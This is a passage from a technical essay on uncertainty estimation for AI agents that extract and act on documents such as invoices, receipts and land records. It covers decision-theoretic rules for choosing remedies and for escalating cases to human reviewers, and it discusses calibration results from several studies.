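Xiao and colleagues offer the spread of the two scores as evidence that they differ. When the visual score was between 0.8 and 0.9, the reasoning score ranged from 0.1 to 1. When the reasoning score was at least 0.9, the visual score ranged from 0.3 to 1. This shows that the model does not just repeat one number. But the scores would also spread out if both were noisy measures of the same general doubt, or if one were useful and the other random.

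One of the paper's examples suggests that doubt about the image can lower the reasoning score. The model has to decide whether a bar chart shows twice as many boys as girls in one school year. It writes that one bar looks about twice as tall as the other and chooses the correct option. The only difficulty is judging the bars, but the model rates its confidence 5 out of 10 for vision and 4 for reasoning.

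A better test would change one source of difficulty at a time and report both scores.

| Change | Reading score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Smudge the digit that decides the case | Should fall | Should stay about the same |
| Keep the page clear but make the approval rule harder | Should stay about the same | Should fall |
| Put a false total in the model's description | Should fall | Should stay about the same |

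The image-removal test resembles the first row but yields only one confidence score. The experiments by Yang and colleagues resemble the third row, but their swap test averages the changes in the two scores. Neither study varies the difficulty of the reasoning while keeping the image and the reading task fixed.

Each score should also detect its own kind of error better than the other score. Xiao and colleagues labelled 1,000 responses by hand as visually correct or incorrect, and VL-Calibration gave clearly lower visual scores to the incorrect ones. This is the most direct evidence that the visual score contains information about misreading. But a general confidence score would probably also be lower for those responses, because misreading an image often leads to a wrong answer. A separate review of wrong answers with overall confidence above 0.40 found that misperceived or invented visual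 details were the most common cause, so the visual score still misses many such errors.

Comparing the two scores on the hand-labelled responses could answer part of the question without new training. If the reasoning score detects visual errors as well as the visual score does, separating the scores doesn't help find misreadings. Testing the reasoning score would require giving the model correct descriptions of the same images, so that any remaining wrong answers come from the reasoning.

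## When does a decision need two uncertainty figures instead of one?

A decision needs separate uncertainty figures for reading and reasoning when the agent can choose between remedies for different faults and trying the wrong one would waste a lot of time or money. If the agent can only act or pass the whole case to someone who starts again from the original page, one figure for the chance of error is enough. The benefit of a second figure depends on how much time or money the remedies take and how reliably the agent can identify the fault from the two figures, and it can be surprisingly small.

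### When one figure is enough

Suppose a wrong decision on an invoice costs 100, and a clerk who redoes the case from the original page costs 10 and always gets it right. The expected cost of acting is 100 times the chance of error, so the agent should act if it is at least 90 percent likely to be right and hand the case over otherwise. A decision that is 85 percent likely to be right goes to the clerk whether the agent is unsure how to read a smudged digit or how to treat the tax, because the clerk will redo both steps.

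This is an example of Chow's rule, published in 1970. Lin and colleagues state it for a program that can either answer or abstain, where abstaining carries a fixed penalty λ and an error carries a penalty of 1. The program should answer if the probability that its answer is right is at least 1 − λ. No other property of the uncertainty affects the choice.

A second figure also adds work, because each figure needs its own checked examples for calibration. The developer has to maintain two scores and set two thresholds, either of which could be wrong. Some successful methods deliberately avoid the split. Soudani and colleagues, for example, designed their score to capture doubt from retrieval and generation together.

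Chow's rule depends on the cost of handing over a case being fixed. If clerks struggle with the same smudges as the reading program, handing over a smudged invoice achieves less than handing over a legible one that falls under a difficult rule. Lin and colleagues describe a more general approach, learning to defer, in which the program hands over a case only if its own expected loss exceeds the other person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. The overall chance of error is then not enough, because the agent also needs an estimate of how well the clerk would do on that case. The same problem arises if the clerk sees only the extracted text, because the clerk can then correct the agent's reasoning but has no way to notice that 8,400 has become 3,400.

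### Two invoices with the same overall doubt

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) argues that when uncertainty isn't broken down by source, often the only practical response is to abstain or fall back on another answer. Knowing the source lets a system choose a response that addresses the cause, such as searching again when it lacks knowledge.

An example with two invoices shows how much a second uncertainty figure can help. A wrong decision again costs 100, and any mistake in reading or reasoning makes the decision wrong. A rescan costs 1 and raises the chance of a correct reading to 0.99. An expert opinion costs 5 and raises the chance of correct reasoning to 0.99, but the expert works from the extracted text and can't fix a misreading.

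| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the reading is right | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Chance that the reasoning is right, given a correct reading | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Chance that the decision is right | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected cost of acting at once | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Expected cost with a rescan | 3.0 | 15.9 |
| Expected cost with an expert opinion | 19.9 | 7.0 |
| Expected cost with both | 8.0 | 8.0 |

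In case A, the rescan raises the chance of a right decision to 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.98, so the expected cost is 1 for the rescan plus 2.0 for the remaining errors. The expert adds 5 to the cost and removes no errors, because the reasoning was already as good as the expert could make it. In case B, the expert removes errors and the rescan does not.

An agent that knows only the 0.85 can tell that both invoices need attention, but not which remedy each needs. Handing either invoice to the clerk from the previous example, at a cost of 10, is worse than applying the right remedy. If the clerk cost 2, handing over both invoices would be the best choice, and the agent wouldn't need the breakdown.

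### What a remedy is worth

Decision theorists call the expected gain from learning something before acting the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it in two steps. Let b be the agent's current probabilities for the possible states of the world θ, and U(θ, a) the benefit of action a if θ is true. The value of acting now is the expected benefit of the best action:

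V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

A question q may bring various answers y, each of which would change the probabilities to b_y. The value of the question is the average value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent should ask the question with the largest value after subtracting its cost, and act once no question is worth its cost.

The value of a rescan depends on the decision it informs. The invoice from an earlier section has a total of 3,200 with probability 0.94 and 8,200 with probability 0.06, and the approval limit is 4,000. Suppose a payment that wrongly skips approval costs 100, a needless request to the manager costs 10, and the agent applies the rule perfectly. Paying without asking has an expected cost of 6 and asking the manager has an expected cost of 9.4, so the agent would pay. A perfect rescan would remove the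 whole expected cost of 6, so if the rescan costs 1, its net value is 5. If the limit were 10,000, both totals would lead to the same decision, and the rescan would be worth nothing for that decision.

In the two-case example, the rescan is worth 12.9 in case A and nothing in case B, and the reverse is true for the expert. These values depend on how the chance of error is split between input and reasoning. The overall chance of error only sets an upper limit on them, since no remedy can save more than the expected cost of the errors.

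Dong and colleagues tested the method on language models that could question a user before acting. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, proposes closed questions, simulates the answers and estimates how much each question would improve its choice. Across four tasks and several penalties per question, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One task mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point if correct, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 on this task, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

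A fixed threshold treats 80 percent confidence in identifying an animal the same as 80 percent confidence in a diagnosis, which probably explains much of that gap. The method had no separate figures for reading and reasoning. It did better because it considered the stakes and the likely effect of each answer. A company that replaces one confidence threshold with two may still be ignoring these more important factors.

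*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies the same principle to a benchmark in which an agent must plan from incomplete records. A person holds the missing facts, and a solver labels each one with the agent's loss from not knowing it. A good agent asks only for the few facts that would change its plan.

An agent can gather information by acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes the value of trying an action, being corrected by the user and acting again. This approach suits a draft that a clerk will read anyway, but not a payment that the company can't recover. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs with the same risk of failure can need different treatment if one error is easy to reverse, such as opening the wrong file, and the other is not, such as emailing the wrong person.

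A remedy can fail or make results worse, so the company has to measure how often each remedy succeeds as well as how doubtful each case is. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that interrupting agents with a critic's corrections made agents that usually succeeded do worse, sometimes much worse, while agents that often failed improved by about 1 to 3 percentage points. In the invoice example, if the smudge is on the paper itself, a rescan may leave the reading at 0.86, in which case the expected cost in case A rises to 15.9.

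### How much the second figure saves

Suppose half of the doubtful invoices resemble case A and half resemble case B. An agent with two uncertainty figures can choose the right remedy for each invoice, at an average cost of 5.0. An agent with one figure could always rescan, at an average cost of 9.4, or always consult the expert, at 13.4. Its best fixed policy is to do both, at 8.0, so the second figure saves an average of 3.0 per invoice.

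But an agent with one figure can also rescan first and recalculate the figure. In case A the figure rises to 0.98, so the agent acts, at a total cost of 3.0. In case B it stays at 0.85, so the agent calls the expert, at a total cost of 8.0. The average is 5.5, and the second figure now saves only 0.5, by avoiding the wasted rescans in case B.

Probably the best argument against keeping two figures is that when one remedy is cheap, the agent can find the fault by trying it. Two figures save more when both remedies are expensive. If a rescan also cost 5, perhaps because someone had to retrieve the paper from an archive, trying the remedies in turn would waste 2.5 per invoice on average.

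The approach also requires an overall figure that changes when the document is read more accurately. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model's description of an image, the calibrated scores they tested hardly changed. A score like that could stay at 0.85 after a successful rescan. An agent can avoid this problem by recalculating its confidence from a separate reading score, but then it already has two figures.

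The value of a second score also depends on the mix of cases. If 95 percent of the doubtful invoices are like case A, always rescanning costs 3.6 on average and choosing by case costs 3.2. A company whose errors nearly all come from bad scans should fix the scans before it builds a second score.

### Faulty parts, new readers and responsibility

Supporters also argue that separate figures help developers find the faulty component. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) illustrates this kind of diagnosis with a benchmark that labels search agents' failures by the step where they arose and by type (retrieval, tool use or answer). A wrong fact in an otherwise relevant document counts as a retrieval failure.

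However, these labels are assigned after a run finishes, so they aren't probabilities available before the agent acts. A company can get similar labels by comparing the extracted values with the pages for a sample of wrong decisions. If 80 of 100 wrong payments began with a misread total, the company knows which component to repair, even if the agent never produced a confidence score. This is a reason to keep and check the extracted values, but it doesn't by itself justify scoring every case twice.

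A better reason for separate figures is that staff may replace the reading program. If a new program raises reading accuracy from 94 to 99 percent, and the agent reasons correctly 97 percent of the time from correct inputs, decision accuracy rises from about 91 to 96 percent. Staff can measure the new reading accuracy by comparing extracted fields with the pages. With only an overall score, they would have to collect and grade new decisions.

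But the old reasoning figure may be wrong after the replacement. Suppose one invoice in ten is hard both to read and to reason about, perhaps because of a complicated table. The old program misreads all of these, so the reasoning figure of 0.98 comes only from the easy invoices. The new program reads everything correctly, and the agent reasons correctly on 80 percent of the hard invoices. Using the old figure, the company would expect errors in 2 percent of decisions, but the true rate is 3.8 percent. The old figure was correct for the easy invoices, but the agent now receives the right values from the hard ones too.

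Separate figures reduce the work of recalibration but don't remove the need to check a sample of final decisions. If the agent's model changes, its scores also need retesting. In a ten-task test of a system that writes code, *Beyond "What to Retrieve"* (2026) found that the reliability of uncertainty signals depended strongly on the model that produced them. When a single vision-language model both reads the documents and reasons about them, replacing it changes both figures.

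Some companies might also want separate figures to help assign responsibility for errors, since one supplier may provide the extraction and another the agent. The figures can't settle a dispute on their own, because a reading score of 0.86 doesn't establish whether the reading was correct, and someone still has to look at the page. But the score can show whether the company had a warning. If the extraction supplier reported 0.60 for an account number and the agent paid anyway, the supplier has a defence that a single figure for the whole decision would not have given it.

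### When the two doubts rise together

A poor scan can increase uncertainty in both reading and reasoning, since it may blur the total and scramble the table the agent needs to interpret. If the two uncertainties always rise and fall together, a second figure adds no information.

In the cost example, suppose the chances of correct reading and correct reasoning are both 0.92, which again gives an overall figure of about 0.85. Acting costs 15.4, a rescan 9.9, an expert 13.9 and both remedies 8.0, so the agent should use both. If every doubtful invoice were like this one, the agent could use both remedies whenever the overall figure fell to 0.85 and do as well as it would with two figures.

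Even when input and reasoning uncertainty are highly correlated, they differ in some cases, and the second figure is useful in those. A developer can measure how useful it is by taking a sample of doubtful cases, finding the best remedy for each, and comparing the resulting loss with that of the best policy that uses one figure.

The objection that the split is partly arbitrary also has some merit, as the missing appendix about new suppliers showed. But a developer can choose a remedy without settling whether the search or the reasoning was at fault. If another search would find the appendix, the developer can count the doubt as input uncertainty, because the remedy is to supply the missing input.

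This answer also leaves no special reason to have exactly two figures. Lin and colleagues list five sources of doubt in agents, which need different responses. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user. If it lacks knowledge, it should retrieve more or hand the task over. If a tool is unreliable, it should repeat the query or use an outside check. If errors have built up over several steps, it should make a new plan or return to an earlier state. If several agents agree but share a mistake, arbitration is needed. An invoice agent that can rescan, search again and question the supplier may need three figures, whereas an agent that can only rescan or stop may need just one.

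### Two poor estimates or one good one

Adding a weak score can make an agent's confidence estimate less reliable. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) separately scored the three stages of a search pipeline: planning the search, evaluating the evidence and generating the answer. They combined the scores by assuming that a run succeeds only if every stage does. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the final answer was right, with 200 questions in each row.

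| Questions and model | Planner | Evaluator | Generator | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

On StrategyQA, the planner's and evaluator's scores were no better than chance, and the combined score was slightly worse than the generator's score alone. On HotpotQA, where every stage's score carried some information, the combined score was slightly better. These gaps are small for 200 questions, but the differences in calibration are larger. Compared with the generator's score alone, the combined score raised expected calibration error from 0.37–0.42 to 0.48–0.49 on StrategyQA and lowered it from 0.25–0.27 to 0.11–0.14 on HotpotQA.

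The good calibration on HotpotQA may be partly luck. The rule predicts failure whenever any stage looks doubtful, and the models were wrong more often on HotpotQA, so a pessimistic score was more accurate there. Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't give less weight to an unreliable stage.

An agent's own model may also be a poor source for estimating input uncertainty. Oh and colleagues had the model behind a customer-service agent assign probabilities to the user's messages, and these differed markedly from the probabilities given by the model that had played the user. In the same study, which covered two models in two service settings, token-based and verbalized scores predicted task success with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69.

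These results count against using an untested score, but they don't show that one pooled score is better. The two estimates are rarely equally poor. On familiar kinds of document, trained scores for extracted values reached AUROCs above 0.9, far better than the agent scores that Oh and colleagues measured. Pooling a good reading score with a weak reasoning score could hide the reading score's more reliable warnings. Developers should test each score against its own kind of error and drop any that ranks cases no better than chance.

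In the invoice example, with equal numbers of cases A and B, an agent that picks one remedy and then acts must pick the right one at least 77 percent of the time to beat always using both. If the agent can recalculate its confidence and try the other remedy, it must pick correctly at least 83 percent of the time to beat rescanning first. Two uncertainty figures that identify the fault in 70 percent of cases would be informative, but their accuracy would be too low to meet either threshold.

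### What the clarification study separated

The experiments closest to everyday agent work concern when to ask the user. Matsnev tested the two-figure agent from the first section with five models in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent reports its confidence in its next action and its doubt about the request. Half of the requests lacked details such as a product's colour. If the doubt about the request reached 0.5, the agent had to ask, and it then received the full request.

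Two other agents reported only their confidence in the action. One kept its past confidence scores in its history and the other did not. The table gives averages over the five models.

| | One figure, not kept | One figure, kept | Two figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop: F1 for asking | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| WebShop: correct choice whether to ask | 32% | 29% | 49% |
| WebShop: tasks completed | 10.0% | 7.9% | 10.3% |
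| ALFWorld: F1 for asking | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| ALFWorld: correct choice whether to ask | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| ALFWorld: tasks completed | 41.2% | 41.1% | 37.3% |

The two-figure agent was clearly better than the other two at deciding when to ask. But an agent that always asked would be correct about half the time and have an F1 of about 0.67. Compared with that baseline, the WebShop result is poor and the ALFWorld result is only moderately good.

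Agents that asked better questions did not reliably complete more tasks, even though a justified question brought the missing details. The fall on ALFWorld came mostly from one model, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, which dropped from 54 percent with one unkept figure to 23 percent with two. The other four models rose from 38 to 41 percent on average. Across all five benchmarks, completion fell from 27.8 percent with one kept figure to 27.0 percent with two. Matsnev attributes this drop to the extra reporting taking up reasoning that the task needs, but a gap of 0.8 points could be chance.

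The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the second figure. Its prompt told the two-figure agent to be meticulous about any open detail, explained what a doubt of 0.5 meant and required a question at that level. The other agents received only a general instruction to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. An agent with one figure and the same forceful instructions might have asked questions just as well. Tests on images support this possibility, since asking a model for two scores without a separate training signal brought almost no benefit.

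Matsnev uses one uncertainty figure for the request and another for the next action, but neither measures uncertainty about whether the input was read correctly. The WebShop and ALFWorld agents received their observations as text, so they had nothing to extract from a page. Any misunderstanding of that text would have lowered the same action score that a bad plan would.

### Experiments that come closer to reading and reasoning

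*Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent* (Hao, Wang and Zhou, 2025) describes an agent for phone apps that handles perceptual and decision uncertainty differently. Perceptual uncertainty is the difficulty of finding the relevant button on a crowded screen, so the agent always filters the screen down to the most relevant elements. For decision uncertainty, such as how sweet the user wants a coffee, a model decides whether to ask the user. The agent completed 47.8 percent of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a test of phone agents, against 47.4 percent for the best earlier system in the comparison.

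Neither uncertainty has a number. The agent applies the easier remedy every time and asks for the user's attention only in cases that seem to need it. This resembles the policy of rescanning first, and it shows that a developer can provide separate remedies without separate scores.

*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measures perception and decision uncertainty separately for a model that plans driving manoeuvres from camera images. The perception score, calibrated on 3,000 objects in simulated scenes, is a lower bound on the probability that the model has identified the objects in the image correctly. For the decision score, the model judges whether its plan obeys ten traffic rules, and the researchers calibrate its probability of "yes" with a program that checks plans against the rules.

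The vehicle responds differently to each low score. If the perception score is below 0.7, it takes another image, for instance after turning the camera. If the decision score is below 0.7, it does not carry out the plan. The researchers also retrained the model on plans that had passed the rule checker, leaving out images with low perception scores.

In 50 real scenes, looking again raised the average perception score from 0.84 to 0.94 but the average decision score only from 0.28 to 0.31. Even with the better images, the original model's plans had a 32 percent chance of obeying the rules. Retraining raised this to 96 percent, compared with 93 percent for the same kind of training without the perception filter. The original model was much like case B, because its main fault was in planning and better images could not fix it. A developer could not have learned this from a single low score,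 but could have discovered it by looking again and finding that the plans were still bad.

After retraining, 4 of the 50 plans broke a rule. All four had decision scores below 0.7, so refusing to carry out plans below that threshold removed every violation. With so few violations, the true violation rate after refusal could still be several percent. The benefit also depends on how many sound plans the threshold blocked.

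This test separates reading from reasoning most directly, but it doesn't show that two figures work better than one. In the main experiments, no agent uses a single pooled score to trigger the same remedies. Retraining happens once, before the vehicle drives, so the vehicle never has to choose between two remedies for a given scene. The decision score also mixes reading with reasoning, because the model judges its plan from the same image it may have misread. The model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, is several generations old.

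Researchers could test whether two figures are better than one by giving two agents the same documents and the same remedies, such as a rescan or an expert opinion, at the same prices. One agent would see separate uncertainty figures for reading and reasoning. The other would see only the overall chance of error, which it could recalculate after each remedy. The researchers would then compare the total cost of errors and remedies, because a better AUROC for either figure would not show that the agent had made better choices.

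## When should a doubtful input be sent to a person?

An agent should send a doubtful input to a person when the expected loss from acting on it exceeds the cost of a review plus the expected loss from the reviewer's own mistakes. Doubt alone doesn't justify a review, because many doubtful fields could not change what the agent does. The rule depends on how often reviewers catch errors that look plausible, and the evidence on that is thin and mostly discouraging.

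### The cost rule

Let q be the probability that a value is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong value, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the value is wrong after the review. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, while a review has an expected cost of c + rL. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the condition under which review is cheaper:

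q < 1 − r − c/L

With a loss L of 100, a review cost c of 2 and a perfect reviewer (r = 0), the threshold is 0.98. When r is zero, the rule is Chow's rule with a penalty of c/L for abstaining. If the reviewer leaves one value in a hundred wrong, the threshold falls to 0.97. That error rate is realistic for people who type values from a page. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that the share of values with an entry error ranged from 0.02 to 2.1 percent across four sites.

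A less reliable reviewer should therefore receive fewer cases. If a review costs at least as much as a wrong value, the agent should never request one.

Lonkar's formula uses the same r for every value, which fits a clerk who reads the field directly from the page. If the clerk instead checks the agent's draft and never changes a correct value to a wrong one, errors can remain only where the draft already had them. If this clerk misses a share m of the errors, the expected loss after review is m(1 − q)L, and the condition becomes q < 1 − c/((1 − m)L). The table gives both thresholds for a review cost of 2.

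| Loss from a wrong value | Perfect reviewer | Clerk who reads afresh and is wrong 1% of the time | Clerk who checks the draft and misses 30% of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| 10,000 | 0.9998 | 0.9898 | 0.9997 |

The two clerks are interchangeable when the loss is 100, but not when it is 10,000. If the agent is 99.5 percent sure of an account number, replacing its reading with that of a clerk who is wrong 1 percent of the time makes an error more likely, but a check of the draft is still worth paying for.

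Some reviews also take more work than others. A clerk can confirm a legible total in seconds but may have to phone the supplier about a smudged one. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) accounts for this by letting the cost of review in Chow's rule vary from case to case.

The rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. An agent with a threshold of 0.98 doesn't need to know whether a field's probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But errors close to the threshold matter. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) also cites work showing that Chow's rule does badly when the probability estimates are far off. If the accuracy of fields with scores near the threshold is 98 percent, checking about 200 of them would estimate it with a standard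 error of one percentage point.

### Doubt that could not change the action

The simplest rule sends an invoice to a clerk whenever the confidence in any field falls below a threshold. If each of twenty fields has a 5 percent chance of falling below it, independently of the others, this rule sends 64 percent of invoices to a clerk. If the approval decision depends only on the supplier, the total and the currency, checking only those three fields reduces that to 14 percent.

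A better trigger also accounts for what the agent would lose under each plausible reading. For example, the earlier invoice's total is 3,200 with probability 0.94 and 8,200 with probability 0.06. A threshold of 0.98 on input confidence escalates the invoice regardless of the approval limit. If wrongly skipping approval costs 100 and a review costs 2, the better trigger escalates the approval decision when the limit is 4,000 but not when it is 10,000.

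Suppose the amount due is 3,200 with probability 0.94 and 8,200 with probability 0.06. Correcting an underpayment costs 10, because the supplier will send a reminder, and correcting an overpayment costs 200. Paying 3,200 then has an expected loss of 0.6, so the agent should pay. If the probabilities were reversed, the input confidence would still be 0.94, but paying 8,200 would have an expected loss of 12, so the agent should ask.

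This trigger works only if the true reading is among the alternatives. The agent can allow for a missing reading by assuming that any unassigned probability belongs to a value that would change the action. If the list gives 0.90 to 3,200 and 0.07 to 3,280, then with the limit of 4,000 the remaining 0.03 has an expected loss of 3, so the invoice goes to the clerk even though both listed readings lead to the same decision. Neither trigger catches a silent error with a confidence of 0.999.

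A plain threshold on input confidence makes more sense when nobody knows how the value will be used. A land registry can't check whether another reading of a plot number would change the action, because the action may be a sale twenty years later. An agent that files an invoice in a database used by other programs has the same problem.

### Cheaper steps to try first

A program can often settle a doubtful input for much less than a clerk's review would cost. If a second reading by the program costs 0.05 and a review costs 2, the second reading saves money if it settles more than one in forty doubtful cases, provided it settles them correctly.

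Rereading the existing scan at a higher resolution is among the easiest options, since nobody has to fetch the paper original. In Munim and colleagues' experiments on land records, one trained model scored 89.9 percent at the resolution used in training and 93.0 percent at a higher one.

Checking sums and checksums takes very little computation. On a bank statement, each balance should equal the previous one plus credits and minus debits, so a missing minus sign shows up at once. Lonkar warns that a check can fail because the document itself doesn't add up, even if the agent read it correctly, and that a value the document doesn't support can pass by coincidence. Lonkar also recommends limiting retries, then putting the case in a queue for human review. Without a limit, an agent could keep rereading the document until it gets a figure that passes.

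The value of a second reader depends heavily on the input it gets. *AtomCite* (2026) tests programs that check whether a cited page supports a claim. The version given the page image caught 97 to 99 percent of the errors that human annotators had confirmed, and every error it missed was a claim with partial support. A version given only plain OCR text caught more than 99 percent but also wrongly flagged nearly half of the sound claims, which would have sent most of the work to people.

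Other machine checkers do much worse. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data about ten published sources and asked a language model to review it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed all 40 cells the researchers had swapped between rows or columns. It sometimes cited page numbers for text that was not in the source. Newer models would probably do better, but a company should test any checker with its own planted errors before relying on it.

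Missing content is the hardest case for a machine as well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies models that compare an AI-written clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. One judge scored a faulty note below its correct twin 89 percent of the time when the error was something written in the note. When the error was an omission, the figure was only 56 percent, even with an explicit instruction to report omissions, and chance alone would give 50 percent. A better approach was to list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then look for each one in the note. One method of this kind caught 25 percent of faulty notes with false alarms on 3 percent of sound ones, and another caught 37 percent with false alarms on 6 percent. An invoice agent could similarly count the rows on the page before it looks at the extracted table.

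### Thresholds with a guarantee

The cost rule requires a loss value for every kind of error. Many companies instead set a maximum error rate for the fields they accept without review. The OCBC researchers, for example, set a target of 10 percent and accepted 49 percent of invoice fields. Choosing the threshold so that the error rate among accepted fields stays below such a target is called selective risk control.

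A target of this kind limits the average error rate, while the cost rule applies to each field separately. Suppose a system accepts 80 fields that are 99 percent likely to be right and 20 that are 55 percent likely to be right. The expected number of errors is 9.8 in 100 fields, which meets a 10 percent target. Under the cost rule, however, each of the 20 weak fields has an expected loss of 45 and should go to a clerk, whose review costs 2.

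The usual procedure takes a set of labelled fields and finds the lowest threshold at which

(1 + errors among accepted fields) / (1 + number of accepted fields) ≤ target

Nine errors among 99 accepted fields, for example, just meet a 10 percent target. The method belongs to the conformal family, whose guarantees hold for any model but require the labelled and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) point out in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* that selecting confident cases can break this condition, because a threshold computed only from the labelled cases treats the new one differently. Their exact method computes the selection threshold from the labelled cases and the new case together, so it must repeat the calculation for every new case. The guarantee does not cover the cases that the system rejects.

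These guarantees concern the average over many possible sets of labelled data, so the threshold a company gets from its own set may be a bad one. Learn-then-Test gives a stronger assurance. It calculates how likely so few errors would be if a candidate threshold's true error rate were at the target, and keeps the threshold only if that probability is low enough. With a 10 percent target and 90 percent confidence, 22 accepted fields without an error are enough, because a system with a true error rate of 10 percent would produce that result less than one time in ten. With one error it takes 38 fields, and with two it takes 52. The test must be stricter when many thresholds are tried, because each is another chance for a lucky result. Dividing the 10 percent risk left by 90 percent confidence equally among fifteen thresholds raises the 22 fields to 48.

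### How the guarantees hold up on receipts

Gurram tested these methods on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from the text of 800 receipts, and released the software as VerifyDoc. Only 49 percent of the fields were correct by the study's automatic labels. Gurram repeatedly split the receipts in half, set the threshold on one half and measured errors on the other. The usual procedure failed in three ways.

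Fields on the same receipt tend to be wrong together, so a thousand fields provide only about as much evidence as five hundred independent ones. On an earlier set of about 6,900 fields, the error rate among accepted fields averaged 10.5 percent against a target of 10 percent and exceeded the target in half of the splits.

Using the same fields to train the confidence score and to set the threshold did more harm. The system accepted 42 percent of fields, but 12.7 percent of those were wrong, and it missed the target in 95 percent of splits. With separate fields for each step, it accepted 27 percent of fields, and 9.2 percent of those were wrong.

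The last failure came from tied scores. In one run, the software silently skipped a step that measured whether the receipt's text supported each value. This left so few distinct scores that even the highest reachable threshold accepted 245 fields at once. Of those, 11.4 percent were wrong, so no threshold could meet the target. When the same signal was removed from an intact dataset, the share of fields the system could accept with a guarantee fell from 3.0 to 0.1 percent.

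The table shows the results after Gurram corrected for these problems, with a target of 10 percent throughout.

| Guarantee | Fields accepted | Error rate among them | Splits over the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 19 of 40 |
| With 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 of 40 |
| The same, adjusted for errors that fall together | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0 of 40 |
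| With 90% confidence, if documents are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0 of 40 |

Only the last guarantee rests on an assumption that suits real documents, and under it the system leaves 94 percent of the fields to people. In 19 of the 40 splits, it accepted nothing. Part of the drop from 32 to 6 percent accepted is due to the first row's more powerful confidence score, not to the stricter guarantee. The first guarantee also held on average for two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-14B, but their confidence signals were weaker, so the system accepted only 15 to 17 percent of their fields, and almost none under the stricter guarantees.

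The stricter rows group fields by how clearly the software could find the value on the receipt, and each group has its own threshold. A bare "2" that matches eight places equally well gets an eighth of the credit of a unique match. In the second row, a single threshold would have accepted about 9 percent of fields instead of 17 percent. But a single threshold did better on a set of forms where the model was more accurate.

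A human audit suggests that the system was safer than these figures imply. Three annotators checked 149 accepted fields and found two wrong, or 1.3 percent (95 percent interval 0.2 to 4.8). The automatic labels erred only by marking correct values wrong, and 21 percent of the values they marked wrong were right. If that share held for the whole set, about 60 percent of the fields were correct rather than 49 percent.

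That share can't by itself explain why the error rate fell from almost 10 percent to 1.3 percent. The labelling mistakes were probably concentrated among the accepted fields, because a value that an automatic grader marks wrong but that has strong support on the page is often right. With better labels, the system could have accepted more fields at the same target. Noisy labels can also reverse a comparison. In *AtomCite*, the checker that used only OCR text looked better than the image-based one until human annotators replaced the automatic labels.

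### A working system for land records

The Bengali land records system sends every page to a person and varies how much work that person does. Its model has 3 billion parameters and runs on one workstation, because the registers may not leave government offices. The model drafts each record, a staff member checks the draft against the scan, and a second person approves it.

A field's confidence is the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in it. A page gets a quick check if every field has a confidence of at least 0.99 and no validation rule has raised a warning (about a duplicate plot number, for instance). The reviewer sees the values in large type and either confirms them with one key or opens the full editor. All other pages get a field-by-field review.

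Munim and colleagues tested the confidence rule on index pages from 15 villages that the model had not seen in training. The rule sent 2,702 pages, or 53 percent, to the quick check. All but 19 of these (99.3 percent) were correct in every field, compared with 87 percent of all pages.

| Threshold | Pages sent to the quick check | Fully correct among them | Villages below 99% | Wrong pages sent to full review |
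|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 73.0% | 98.6% | 7 of 15 | 92.0% |
| 0.98 | 62.7% | 99.0% | 7 of 15 | 95.4% |
| 0.99 | 52.8% | 99.3% | 5 of 15 | 97.2% |
| 0.995 | 40.5% | 99.7% | 3 of 15 | 99.0% |
| 0.999 | 12.6% | 99.9% | 1 of 15 | 99.9% |

In these figures, pages that scored between 0.98 and 0.99 were wrong about 2.4 percent of the time. If a full review catches every error and a quick check catches none, giving these pages a full review is worthwhile when an undetected wrong page costs more than about 40 times as much as the extra checking. It seems safe to assume that an error in a land ownership record costs more than that.

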